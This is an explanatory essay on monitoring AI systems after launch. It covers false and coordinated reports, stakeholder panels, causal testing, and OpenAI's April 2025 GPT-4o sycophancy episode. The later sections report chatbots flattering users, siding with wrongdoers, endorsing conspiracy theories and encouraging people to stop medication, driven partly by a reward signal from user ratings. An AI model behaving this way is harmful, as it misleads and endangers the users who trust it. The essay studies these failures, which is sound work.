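Some people report harms that did not happen, often in good faith. Dai, Gradu and colleagues show how this affects what an administrator can conclude. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of a group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population. If t is greater than f and the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then

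share of the group harmed ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group must have suffered the harm. If f is 1.5 instead, that minimum falls to zero. An administrator who expects many false reports can raise β, but will then wait longer for an alert. Asking for evidence, such as a transcript, would also help, though people may be reluctant to share their most private conversations.

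Coordinated reports are a greater threat, because a fairly small campaign can distort the result. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 100 of 1,000 genuine reports, so it is not over-represented. If an organised campaign adds 91 false reports from supposed members, the group's share of reports rises to 17.5%. A company could also use false reports to hide a real problem. If the group had sent 200 of the 1,000 genuine reports, 143 false reports from supposed non-members would lower its share from 20% to 17.5%.

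The CFPB already seems to have this problem. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. About 88% concerned credit reporting. The bureau blames several factors, including firms that promise to repair people's credit by challenging accurate records, and the use of language models and AI agents. Writing a detailed, well-written complaint used to take some effort, which discouraged people from inventing one, but a program can now write thousands.

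The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. People must now attest that their information is true and that they have already disputed the record with the credit bureau, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. This will probably deter some abuse, but it may also deter people with a genuine problem and little time. A consumer advocate quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* objects that credit bureaus struggle to tell legitimate complaints from the rest. Similar wording, for example, does not prove that a complaint is false, because honest people also use templates.

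For AI systems, a less burdensome safeguard would be to accept reports only from verified users and count each person once per problem. Developers could do this easily, but an outsider would need their help, and this rule would exclude affected people who have no account. The administrator could also investigate a random sample of reports to estimate how many are genuine. This would keep the form open to everyone while limiting the damage from a campaign of false reports.

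### Missing reports

Most people who experience a problem never report it. They may not know they can, think it worth the trouble, or realise that anything went wrong. Groups also differ in how readily they report, and people who distrust institutions or speak another language may be the least likely to do so. Their missing reports can make a harmful system look fair in the comparison of shares, whereas equal under-reporting across groups would only slow the comparison down.

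A button inside the product, available when something goes wrong, should bring in more reports than a form on a government website. But it may not be enough, since the scribe had such an option and 415 of the 470 doctors never left a written comment. Administrators could also pay people for reports that turn out to be correct, or publish summaries so that others with the same problem come forward. Both could change what people report as well as how much, because payment attracts people who want the money and summaries may suggest complaints to readers.

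Limiting the influence of frequent reporters can discard good information. Dai, Huang and colleagues tried a simple method of handling the most active doctors, but it did not solve the problem. If a specialist files 67 reports about real errors, counting them as one would hide how persistent the errors are. Showing the number of reports alongside the number of people who filed them is probably better.

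Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how many reports are missing. Researchers have estimated how readily each neighbourhood reports problems to its city government by counting how many people report the same problem, such as a fallen tree. This works because many people walk past the same tree. A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human witness, so there are no duplicate reports to count.

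The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of users, including those who have never reported anything, what happened to them and whether they reported it. The administrator could then estimate b instead of guessing it. This would be expensive for rare harms because, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the chatbot update, a survey would need about 11,600 people per group to distinguish a 1.4% rate of harm from a 1% rate. Few administrators could survey all 115 groups in the mortgage example this way, but administrators could use reports to choose which two or three to survey first.

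## Continuing engagement with the people affected

Stakeholder engagement gives users, affected non-users and their representatives a part in choosing what questions to ask and deciding what to do with the answers. Surveys and report forms collect people's experiences but leave those decisions to whoever runs them. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues expect engagement to reveal unanticipated uses and benefits, gradual declines in performance, and assumptions developers did not know they were making. People who take part only before launch can do little more than guess at most of these.

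### A maths tutor over two rounds

Suppose a city's secondary schools adopt an AI tutor that helps pupils with maths homework. The schools set up a panel that meets once a term and is made up of pupils, parents and teachers, including a few pupils who do not use the tutor.

The company that makes the tutor proposes to measure how many exercises pupils complete. The parents and teachers care more about whether pupils still try a problem before asking for help. The evaluators therefore count the hints pupils request per exercise, and each term they set a short test that pupils take without the tutor.

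After a term, hint requests have risen from 1.2 to 2.0 per exercise. The teachers suspect laziness. The pupils on the panel explain that their schools give marks for finished homework, so many of them click through the hints late at night to get it done. The usage records don't show this reason. Removing the hints would hurt weaker pupils most, so the panel recommends that the tutor ask for an attempt before it gives a hint, and that teachers stop giving marks for completion. The schools and the company agree.

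By the next meeting, requests have fallen to 0.9 hints per exercise, so the remedy has worked by the measure from the first round. But one pupil, who is learning English, says she had been using the hints to get each question in simpler words, and now leaves a question blank when she cannot read it. The evaluators check the records and find that the share of questions left blank has risen from 6% to 16% among pupils who are learning English, while staying at 4% among everyone else. Nobody had noticed because these pupils are only a tenth of the total, so the overall share has risen only from 4.2% to 5.2%.

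The company adds a button that rephrases a question without helping to solve it, and the evaluators change what they measure. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a way to record such changes. Evaluators write up people's concerns in a "Context Brief", with the construct and indicators for each one. In their example, a rail company is considering AI software that ranks job applicants, and the worry that the tool is "shifting liability to our frontline workers" becomes the construct of accountability. For the tutor, the second brief would add a row to the first:

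| | Concern | Construct | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Pupils may stop trying problems themselves | Independent effort | Hints per exercise; scores in tests without the tutor |
| Added in the second round | Some pupils cannot read the questions | Access to the homework | Questions left blank by pupils learning English; use of the rephrasing button |

Holmes and colleagues point out that people can compare successive briefs to see how the measures have changed. This also guards against a company dropping an embarrassing measure and presenting the change as learning. It would be sensible for the schools to keep counting hints for at least a few more terms, and to write down why they added each new measure.

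### The Alan Turing Institute's procedure

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has published a more formal procedure for civil servants who run AI projects. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) sets out the first step, a stakeholder analysis. The project team describes the system, lists everyone who may affect it or be affected by it, considers what could happen to them, and assesses how "salient" each group is. Salience depends on how much the project could affect the group's interests or rights, how much the group can influence the project, and how urgent its claim on the outcome is.

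These criteria can favour very different groups. The company that sells the tutor has a lot of influence, while a pupil who is learning English has a strong interest but almost no influence. The institute therefore has teams ask which groups have limited influence and how this could affect who benefits. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds shape what they notice, which the institute calls a positionality reflection. For example, a team in which nobody has studied maths in a second language has more reason to involve people who have.

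The team then decides how much say to give people. The institute distinguishes four degrees of involvement:

| Degree | What people can do | Example for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn about decisions | The schools write to parents about a new feature |
| Consult | Give their views on topics the team has chosen | Pupils answer a survey about the hints |
| Partner | Share decisions about what to examine and what to do | A panel and the schools agree on the measures together |
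| Empower | Set the agenda and make decisions | A jury of pupils and parents decides whether to renew the contract |

The institute rates people's control as low whether the team informs them or consults them. It recommends more involvement when a system could do more harm, or when the team lacks relevant experience. This is reasonable but partly circular, because the team itself first estimates the harm. A team that fails to foresee a problem may decide that a newsletter is enough, and will then be less likely to hear about it.

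Reopening the question later makes this mistake easier to correct. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this through a stakeholder impact assessment, a written record of a project's possible harms and benefits that the team checks with affected people where appropriate. The team completes it during design, revisits it after training and testing the model, and returns to it repeatedly after launch. At that stage, the team compares what it expected with monitoring data and with reports from staff and the public. It asks whether any unintended harm has occurred and how to repair it, and whether the population has changed since the model was trained. It also reconsiders whom to involve and how much, and sets dates for the next consultation and the next reassessment.

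Leslie and colleagues illustrate this with an invented council that uses a model to find sites for new housing. During development, the model suggested too few sites, so the team removed a feature that recorded how much of each site was green or public space. After launch, the model does well on its tests and housebuilding speeds up, but residents report problems. A teenager says there is a plan to build over the community garden he helps run. A restaurant owner says landlords are refusing to renew leases because the council's list of suitable sites has attracted buyers. A woman with limited mobility is relieved to get an accessible home, but the only leisure centre nearby closed last year, which the model's data did not reflect.

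Each complaint has a different cause: a design choice, a change in planning policy that the team had built into the model, and outdated data. None of them would have appeared in the model's accuracy score. The team can update the model or stop using it, and Leslie and colleagues describe both outcomes. An update that restores the green-space feature protects the parks, but small businesses continue to suffer. If the council stops using the model and consults residents about what it should aim for, residents welcome the change, but housebuilding falls back to its old pace while people wait for homes. The case is invented, so it shows how the procedure is supposed to work but provides no evidence that it does.

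### When to start a new round

Leslie and colleagues say teams should set the date of the next reassessment in advance, in proportion to how much harm the system could do. Teams should also reconsider their assessment when they change the system, its surroundings change, or its effects grow in scale or scope.

Changes in a system's surroundings are easy to miss because the software hasn't changed. In children's social care, for instance, a parent's own childhood in foster care has statistically predicted abuse or neglect. Leslie and colleagues point out that this relationship depends on foster care having worked badly in the past. If the service improves, the predictor becomes weaker, and a model that still relies on it will misjudge families.

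For the maths tutor, a new exam syllabus or an extension to primary schools would be good reasons to convene the panel early. Software updates are harder to handle. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, note that rapid development cycles make it difficult to hold a system still long enough to assess it. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could not convene a panel each time. It could instead recalculate the measures from earlier rounds after every update, and convene the panel only when one of them crosses a limit the panel had agreed on.

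This rule alone would have missed the problem with the tutor, because the agreed measure improved. Affected people therefore need a way to start a round themselves, for example if three panel members request one or if enough similar reports arrive. Watkins and colleagues observe that harm can prompt an assessment once it is too large to ignore, but by then many people may have suffered it.

### Panels, juries and representatives

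In panels like the one in the tutoring example, someone who helped to choose a measure last year can draw on that experience to judge whether it still makes sense. Turing's citizens' panels can have from dozens to thousands of members. They are expensive to maintain, and the organisers have to keep updating the membership so that it still resembles the population.

A citizens' jury is better suited to one difficult decision, such as whether to renew the tutor's contract. The institute describes it as 12 to 24 people who meet for two to seven days to discuss a clearly framed set of questions. Repeated surveys reach far more people at a much lower cost, and can show a trend if the questions stay the same. An open question at the end of each survey would let people raise something new, and their answers could suggest questions for the next one.

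Workers often already have representatives. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar et al., 2024), which reviews participation in other fields, describes how Indian law recognises trade unions and regulates collective bargaining. Unlike a focus group, a union has a continuing relationship with the employer and something to bargain with. In a hospital that uses an AI scribe, for example, a union could negotiate how much time doctors get to check the scribe's notes. Patients rarely have an organisation with comparable power, so patient representatives on a hospital committee would depend much more on a rule requiring the hospital to answer them.

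### Interviews by outsiders

Engagement can also take the form of interviews by people independent of the team that built the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) sets out a procedure for this. It borrows the term "assurance" from accounting, where it covers how a company produces its records as well as whether they are accurate. The interviewer identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The interviewer asks them about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to its monitoring, and collects documents, data and code. The interviewer then grades each aspect of the system on four levels, from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", and recommends improvements. At the next visit, the interviewer checks whether the organisation has made them and, if not, what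 prevented it.

Kim and colleagues tried the interviews on two real systems:

| | Tool for tagging business documents | Tool for allocating housing assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large private firm | Large public agency |
| State of the system | Already withdrawn | In testing |
| People interviewed | 4 employees | 7 people, including 3 end-users |
| Frequency | One round, with interviews of 1–2 hours | One round, with interviews of 1–2 hours |
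| A problem they described | The firm had not adequately consulted the staff who were meant to use it | An end-user wanted information about the tool's effects and had no way to get it |
| Reported change to the system | None | None |

The interviews uncovered problems. A designer of the tagging tool said that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and a leader said the project came from the firm's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. The first case also exposed gaps in the interviewers' questions, which they filled before the second case.

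But neither system was in live use, and nobody interviewed the people who needed housing. One end-user doubted that these people would understand the questions. That is a good reason to rewrite the questions, since they have the most to lose if the tool allocates housing badly. Kim and colleagues also did not examine the systems' data or performance in these trials. They call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time to see whether their systems improve.

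There is little evidence that engagement changes AI systems in live use. Dai, Huang and colleagues report no change to the AI scribe as a result of doctors' comments. This lack of evidence is common in the field. Kim and colleagues cite a review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence even suggesting that they were usable or effective.

### Consent after launch

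One can also argue for continuing engagement on principle, whether or not it improves the system. Dai, Raji and colleagues, who proposed aggregated individual reporting, argue for it from democratic theory. They observe that research on "democratic" AI mostly asks how the public could help design a system, for example by voting on the rules a chatbot should follow. This treats public input like an election, which is only part of what makes a government legitimate. Citizens must also be able to object to what the government does, and ultimately to withdraw their consent, for as long as it stays in power. If the comparison between AI systems and governments holds, people need a collective way to raise problems with an AI system for as long as it is in use.

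The analogy between a company and a government is strongest where people cannot leave. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, whereas someone who dislikes a law still has to obey it. This difference seems important for an adult who uses a chatbot for recipes. It matters much less for a pupil whose school requires the tutor, a loan applicant whose bank uses an algorithm, or the husband of someone whose chatbot keeps calling him toxic. Where people cannot leave, a company also faces less pressure from the risk of losing customers. Dai, Raji and colleagues themselves describe the analogy as rough.

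A second difficulty is that a right to complain is much weaker than a right to withdraw consent. Binding consent exists in other fields. Jauhar and colleagues cite an Indian law that requires the state to get consent from 80% of the affected families before it acquires land for certain projects by private companies. A school system could do something similar by letting the tutor's contract lapse unless parents and pupils vote each year to renew it.

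Such a rule could work in a school, where everyone knows who the pupils are, but nobody could list all the people affected by a public chatbot. A high threshold would also let a fifth of the voters block a tool that helps everyone else, while a low one would let the majority ignore pupils who are learning English. For most systems, giving affected people the power to force a review is probably more realistic than giving them a veto.

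### Participation and accountability

Even well-run engagement may leave people with no power at all. Watkins and colleagues, who studied impact assessments in five fields including environmental protection and human rights, warn that taking part in an assessment does not make anyone accountable to the participants. Following earlier work on public accountability, they list what accountability requires:

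- an actor who gives an account of a system's impact;
- a forum that judges this account and can propose changes;
- a defined relationship between the two;
- criteria for the judgement;
- consequences.

Pupils and parents could participate in the tutoring panel without anyone being accountable to them, if the company listens each term but changes nothing. This would change if the schools had to answer each recommendation in writing and could suspend the contract if the company failed to fix a serious problem. There can also be accountability without participation, for example when a regulator fines a company without speaking to its users.

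Types of assessment differ in how they distribute power. According to Watkins and colleagues, environmental assessment in the United States places advocacy groups in a formal and often adversarial relationship with developers. In a human rights assessment, the company usually hires the experts and then decides voluntarily how to respond to their findings, as Facebook did in Myanmar. Either process may identify harms that nobody remedies, because an assessment only provides information for others to act on.

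Consultation that changes nothing can be worse than no consultation. Watkins and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses consultation to make a harmful project look legitimate. Consultation may become "a performance of caring for those who might be impacted", draw vulnerable people into a harmful process, or reveal their weaknesses to people who want to exploit them. For instance, a public meeting about how scammers use chatbots to target lonely pensioners could show scammers what makes pensioners vulnerable.

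The best reply is for the organisers to say, before the first meeting, which decisions are open, who will make them, and by when they will respond. If all the decisions have already been made, it would be more honest to say that they are informing people than consulting them. Affected people can also put pressure on a company from outside, as ride-hailing drivers did with FairFare's pay data.

### Unpaid work and fatigue

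The people with the most to say often have little time to take part. A parent who works nights may be unable to attend an evening panel, and someone who has already told three committees how they lost their benefits because of an algorithm may not want to do it again. The Turing Institute recommends compensation, childcare and transport, and meetings in places that suit the participants. But people may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them, so it would be better for the schools or an independent body to pay the panel than for the tutor's maker to do so.

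Asking less of people also helps keep them involved. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues suggested asking people fewer questions about project stages they know little about, and said email might sometimes replace an interview. Replacing panel members regularly spreads the work, but knowledge is lost when they leave. The housing tool had already passed through three teams, and one end-user struggled to recall earlier stages clearly. Replacing a third of a panel each year would be a reasonable compromise.

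People are also more likely to stay involved if they can see that their involvement was useful. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a reporting scheme could publish the problems it has found and the changes that followed, and follow up with the people who first noticed those problems. This takes very little effort, although it is uncomfortable when nothing has changed.

### Who takes part

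Volunteers differ from everyone else, and random selection only partly solves this. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a randomly chosen jury of 24 people includes none of its members is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. For a jury of 12, the chance is 54%. If the group makes up only 1% of the population, a jury of 24 would include none of its members 79% of the time. These figures optimistically assume that everyone accepts the invitation.

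Organisers can reserve places for groups that the system could harm most, but a single member cannot speak for a whole group and may say little in front of people with more authority. The Turing Institute warns that focus groups are prone to peer pressure and that powerful participants can steer them. Pupils, for example, might not admit in front of their teachers that they click through the hints, so letting them meet separately first would help.

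Representativeness also matters more for some purposes than others. Evaluators need a representative sample to estimate how many pupils have a problem, but not to discover that it exists. One pupil who could explain why she was leaving questions blank was enough for that, and evaluators could then use the records to check how common the problem was. The objection is therefore most serious when a small panel makes decisions on behalf of everyone else.

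### When groups disagree

People may agree on the facts and still want different things. In the invented planning case, one family urgently needs a larger home and a teenager wants to keep his garden, and more measurement will not reconcile them. Leslie and colleagues suggest that participants distinguish between arguments about consequences and arguments about principles. Doing so clarifies a dispute but does not settle it. Suppose that the tutor's maker could not have added a rephrasing button. Someone judging by total consequences might accept the new rule on hints because nine pupils in ten would get more practice, while someone else might hold that a school must never set homework that some pupils cannot read.

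Leslie and colleagues place considerable faith in open, respectful discussion, although they acknowledge that real discussions often serve whoever is dominant. Watkins and colleagues worry more about the result, warning that weighing costs against benefits can excuse severe harm to a few people for the sake of small benefits to many, as has happened to minority communities living near polluting developments. One protection is to agree in advance which harms no majority can approve. Because an average satisfaction score would hide the disagreement, organisers can also publish the minority's reasons next to the decision, so that evaluators know what to look for in the next round.

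### Cost at global scale

A school can consult people at a meeting in its hall, but a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users who speak many languages. The largest companies could still afford to involve them. Suppose that a provider ran a panel of 24 people in each of 50 countries, and that each panel met four times a year for two days at a time. If members were paid $200 a day, the 9,600 days of participation would cost $1.92 million a year. Staff, translation and recruitment could multiply that several times over, but the total would still be small for a company with billions in revenue. A single school or small charity could not afford it, so smaller organisations would need to share panels or rely on a public body to run them.

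Even with enough money, fifty panels might each want something different from the same model, and 1,200 people would still be a tiny share of its users. A provider could use panels mainly to find problems and suggest explanations, then check these against usage records and larger surveys.

Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models could organise the issues before a meeting, or even stand in for people when direct engagement is difficult. They add that models are less suited to finding out about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure, which usually requires talking to the people involved. For example, a model might well have predicted that a maths tutor would cause trouble for pupils learning English, but is much less likely to have predicted that pupils in these schools were using the hints as a translator.

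Companies may also refuse for reasons other than cost. One of the six experts Kim and colleagues consulted could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Other experts thought companies might more readily accept procedures designed for their industry. Kim and colleagues suggest publishing the results periodically, so that customers and the press can put pressure on companies that do badly. But if publication is voluntary, companies that expect poor results are the least likely to take part.

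## Confirming a signal and acting on it

Panels, reports and usage records can all produce a signal. Somebody then has to decide whether it is serious, find out whether the AI system is the cause, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. Different people usually do these jobs, and any of them can hold up the rest:

| Step | Who acts | Evidence that is enough to move on | Usual causes of delay |
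|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Staff who receive alerts and complaints | Several independent cases, or a single very serious one | Too many alerts, and nobody whose job it is to read them |
| Test of cause | The provider's data scientists, or outside researchers | A comparison with people or periods without the suspected cause | Effects that take months, or no comparison group |
| Decision | Managers at the provider or deployer, sometimes a regulator | Enough to justify the cheapest response that would work | Conflicting measures, lost revenue, fear of lawsuits |
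| Action | Engineers, or the organisation using the system | A remedy that works on the known cases | No quick fix |
| Re-measurement | Ideally people who did not build the remedy | Less harm, and no new problem elsewhere | No measurements from before the remedy |

How much evidence a decision needs depends mostly on what the response would cost. Let p be the probability that the signal is real, H the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting, including whatever users would lose. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × H > C, or

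p > C / H

Suppose that switching off a new feature for two weeks would do a tenth as much harm as the suspected problem would if it were real. The provider should then switch the feature off once it thinks the signal is more than 10% likely to be real. If withdrawing a product that many people rely on would do 80% as much harm as the problem, the provider should be at least 80% sure before withdrawing it. Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, and estimating them involves value judgements, but comparing them this way shows why it is a mistake to demand the same proof for every response.

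### Testing cause in a system people already use

The quickest test is for engineers to send the same prompts to the old and new versions of the model and compare the replies. This may show within hours that an update has made a chatbot more flattering. To learn whether the flattery changes what people do, evaluators have to compare people who use the old version with people who use the new one.

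A staged release makes it fairly easy to test whether an update caused a change. The provider gives the update to a random 1% of its users, then to 10%, then to everyone, and those still waiting serve as a control group. Because the order is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance probably comes from the update. But the control group disappears once everyone has the update, often before habits have had time to form. A provider can avoid this by keeping a small random group on the old version for several months. People also influence each other. If pupils with a new AI tutor share its answers with classmates who have the old one, the comparison will understate the effect, so it would be better to randomise whole schools.

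When nobody has randomised anything, evaluators can compare changes over time in two groups:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose city A's schools get an updated AI tutor in March and city B's get it in September. Between February and June, the share of pupils who ask for help before trying a problem rises from 30% to 42% in city A and from 28% to 35% in city B. The 7-point rise in city B may be due to approaching exams. Subtracting it from the 12-point rise in city A leaves a 5-point effect from the update. This assumes that the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if their shares rose and fell together in earlier years.

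If everyone gets an update on the same day, evaluators have no group without it to compare against. They can still extend the trend from before the update and check whether later data depart from it, a method called interrupted time series. Dai, Garcia and colleagues used a simplified version in their study of forum posts. They note that the full method could support causal claims, but only with further checks and some strong assumptions. One is that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, which is rarely a safe assumption for a product that changes every few weeks.

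### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

Researchers can also recruit volunteers and assign them to different versions of a system. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, with more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The outcomes included loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

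None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so this does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may use it more.

Nor does the trial show that voice and topic don't matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

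n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

people. With about 327 people for each of the three modes, d is 0.22. With 109 in each of the nine groups, it is 0.38. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small, so the trial could easily have missed a diffuse impact.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group without a chatbot. It followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant overall effect on social health. If the groups were equal in size, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more.

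Researchers would learn little about society at large from even a much larger trial of this kind, because it changes the behaviour of a few people while everyone around them carries on as before. If one person in a town stops calling her friends, they can still call each other, but if a fifth of the town stops, people who have never used a chatbot may become lonelier too. Researchers would have to compare whole towns or schools to detect this.

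### Experiments on flattery

Shorter experiments can isolate one behaviour of a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. The researchers first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

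They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see how such replies affect users. In each, chance decided whether participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour or replies that condemned it. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising:

| What participants did | Participants | Increase in feeling in the right | Fall in willingness to make amends |
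|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a conflict and read a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

These are strong results for so little exposure, since the live chats lasted only eight rounds. However, the effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. In letters that participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

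The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from the harsh chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. But the results don't show how much would change if a company only made its chatbot less flattering.

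It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Nobody checked whether participants apologised in the following weeks. The experiments also cannot show whether flattery damages relationships across a whole society, where friends and relatives give advice too and someone may consult a chatbot hundreds of times.

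In the live chats, participants rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality than the other chatbot's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A company choosing between the two by user ratings would therefore pick the flattering one, which made people less willing to apologise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 and has published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). No outsider has had the same access to the evidence, but the second account is quite unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible.

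OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

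Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.

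The measurements looked good but a few people were uneasy, and managers chose to launch the update. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call". The update probably did make people rate the chatbot more highly, so the A/B test was sound as a test of cause. But OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, which doesn't show whether the replies were good for them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Dai, Raji and colleagues recount that people soon complained online that ChatGPT had encouraged users to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI spent the weekend watching user feedback and its internal data, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which reduced much of the problem. On Monday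 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The cycle from launch to rollback lasted five days.

The first account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test updates before release. Only the second account, on 2 May, revealed that testers had expressed doubts. It also announced several changes:

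- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the launch process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who have agreed to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

Allowing doubts to block a launch is probably the most important change, because it could have stopped this update. But OpenAI does not say how many testers must object, or how strongly. Without a clear threshold, managers under pressure to release could once again decide that a vague worry is not enough to block a launch.

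### The slower response to emotional reliance

OpenAI took much longer to act on people's emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its own safety document had discussed this risk in August 2024, and public posts could have triggered an alert that October, so the delay was not due to a lack of warning. A press report, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, says that executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT in March 2025, the month OpenAI and MIT published their trial. It adds that safety researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break during very long sessions, but that some people at the company thought the trial was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of serious harm.

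The sceptics were right that the trial did not show that heavy use causes loneliness. But a reminder to take a break is a very minor intervention, so by the rule above it needs very little evidence. The company could also have shown the reminder to a random half of heavy users to learn whether it helped.

In April, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance still played no part in its launch decisions. In August, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". That month it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

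Many users were upset to lose GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) reports that it came some days after GPT-5's launch. Either way, OpenAI acted far faster on these complaints than on evidence that some people were becoming too attached to the model.

The reversal may have been reasonable, since people had built work and routines around GPT-4o, and suddenly removing a model that a lonely person talks to every day could itself do harm. But it restored access to a model that the company had just described as worse at handling distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* later announced a partial remedy. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a model that reasons for longer and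 follows safety rules more consistently, even if the user had chosen another one.

OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that the customers who had asked for the model's return the previous August had wanted more time to move their work. By then only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to Techzine's report on the announcement. That would be 500,000 people if ChatGPT had 500 million users, the weekly figure OpenAI gave in April 2025. Some business and education customers could use the model in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

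This took much longer than the April rollback for several reasons. OpenAI had no earlier version to restore, because every version of ChatGPT had some users who relied on it. The April update annoyed many people, while those who were most attached to ChatGPT liked it. OpenAI also had to decide first what counted as unhealthy reliance, which is difficult even for specialists. Clinicians who later judged ChatGPT's replies to distressed or attached users for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

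### Did the safeguards work?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after consulting more than 170 clinicians. It trained the model to encourage contact with other people when a user seemed too attached to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three checks on replies to such users:

| What OpenAI checked | Compared with | Result |
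|---|---|---|
| Replies in recent live use | GPT-5 in August | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| 507 replies to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5 in August | Good replies rose from 50% to 97% |

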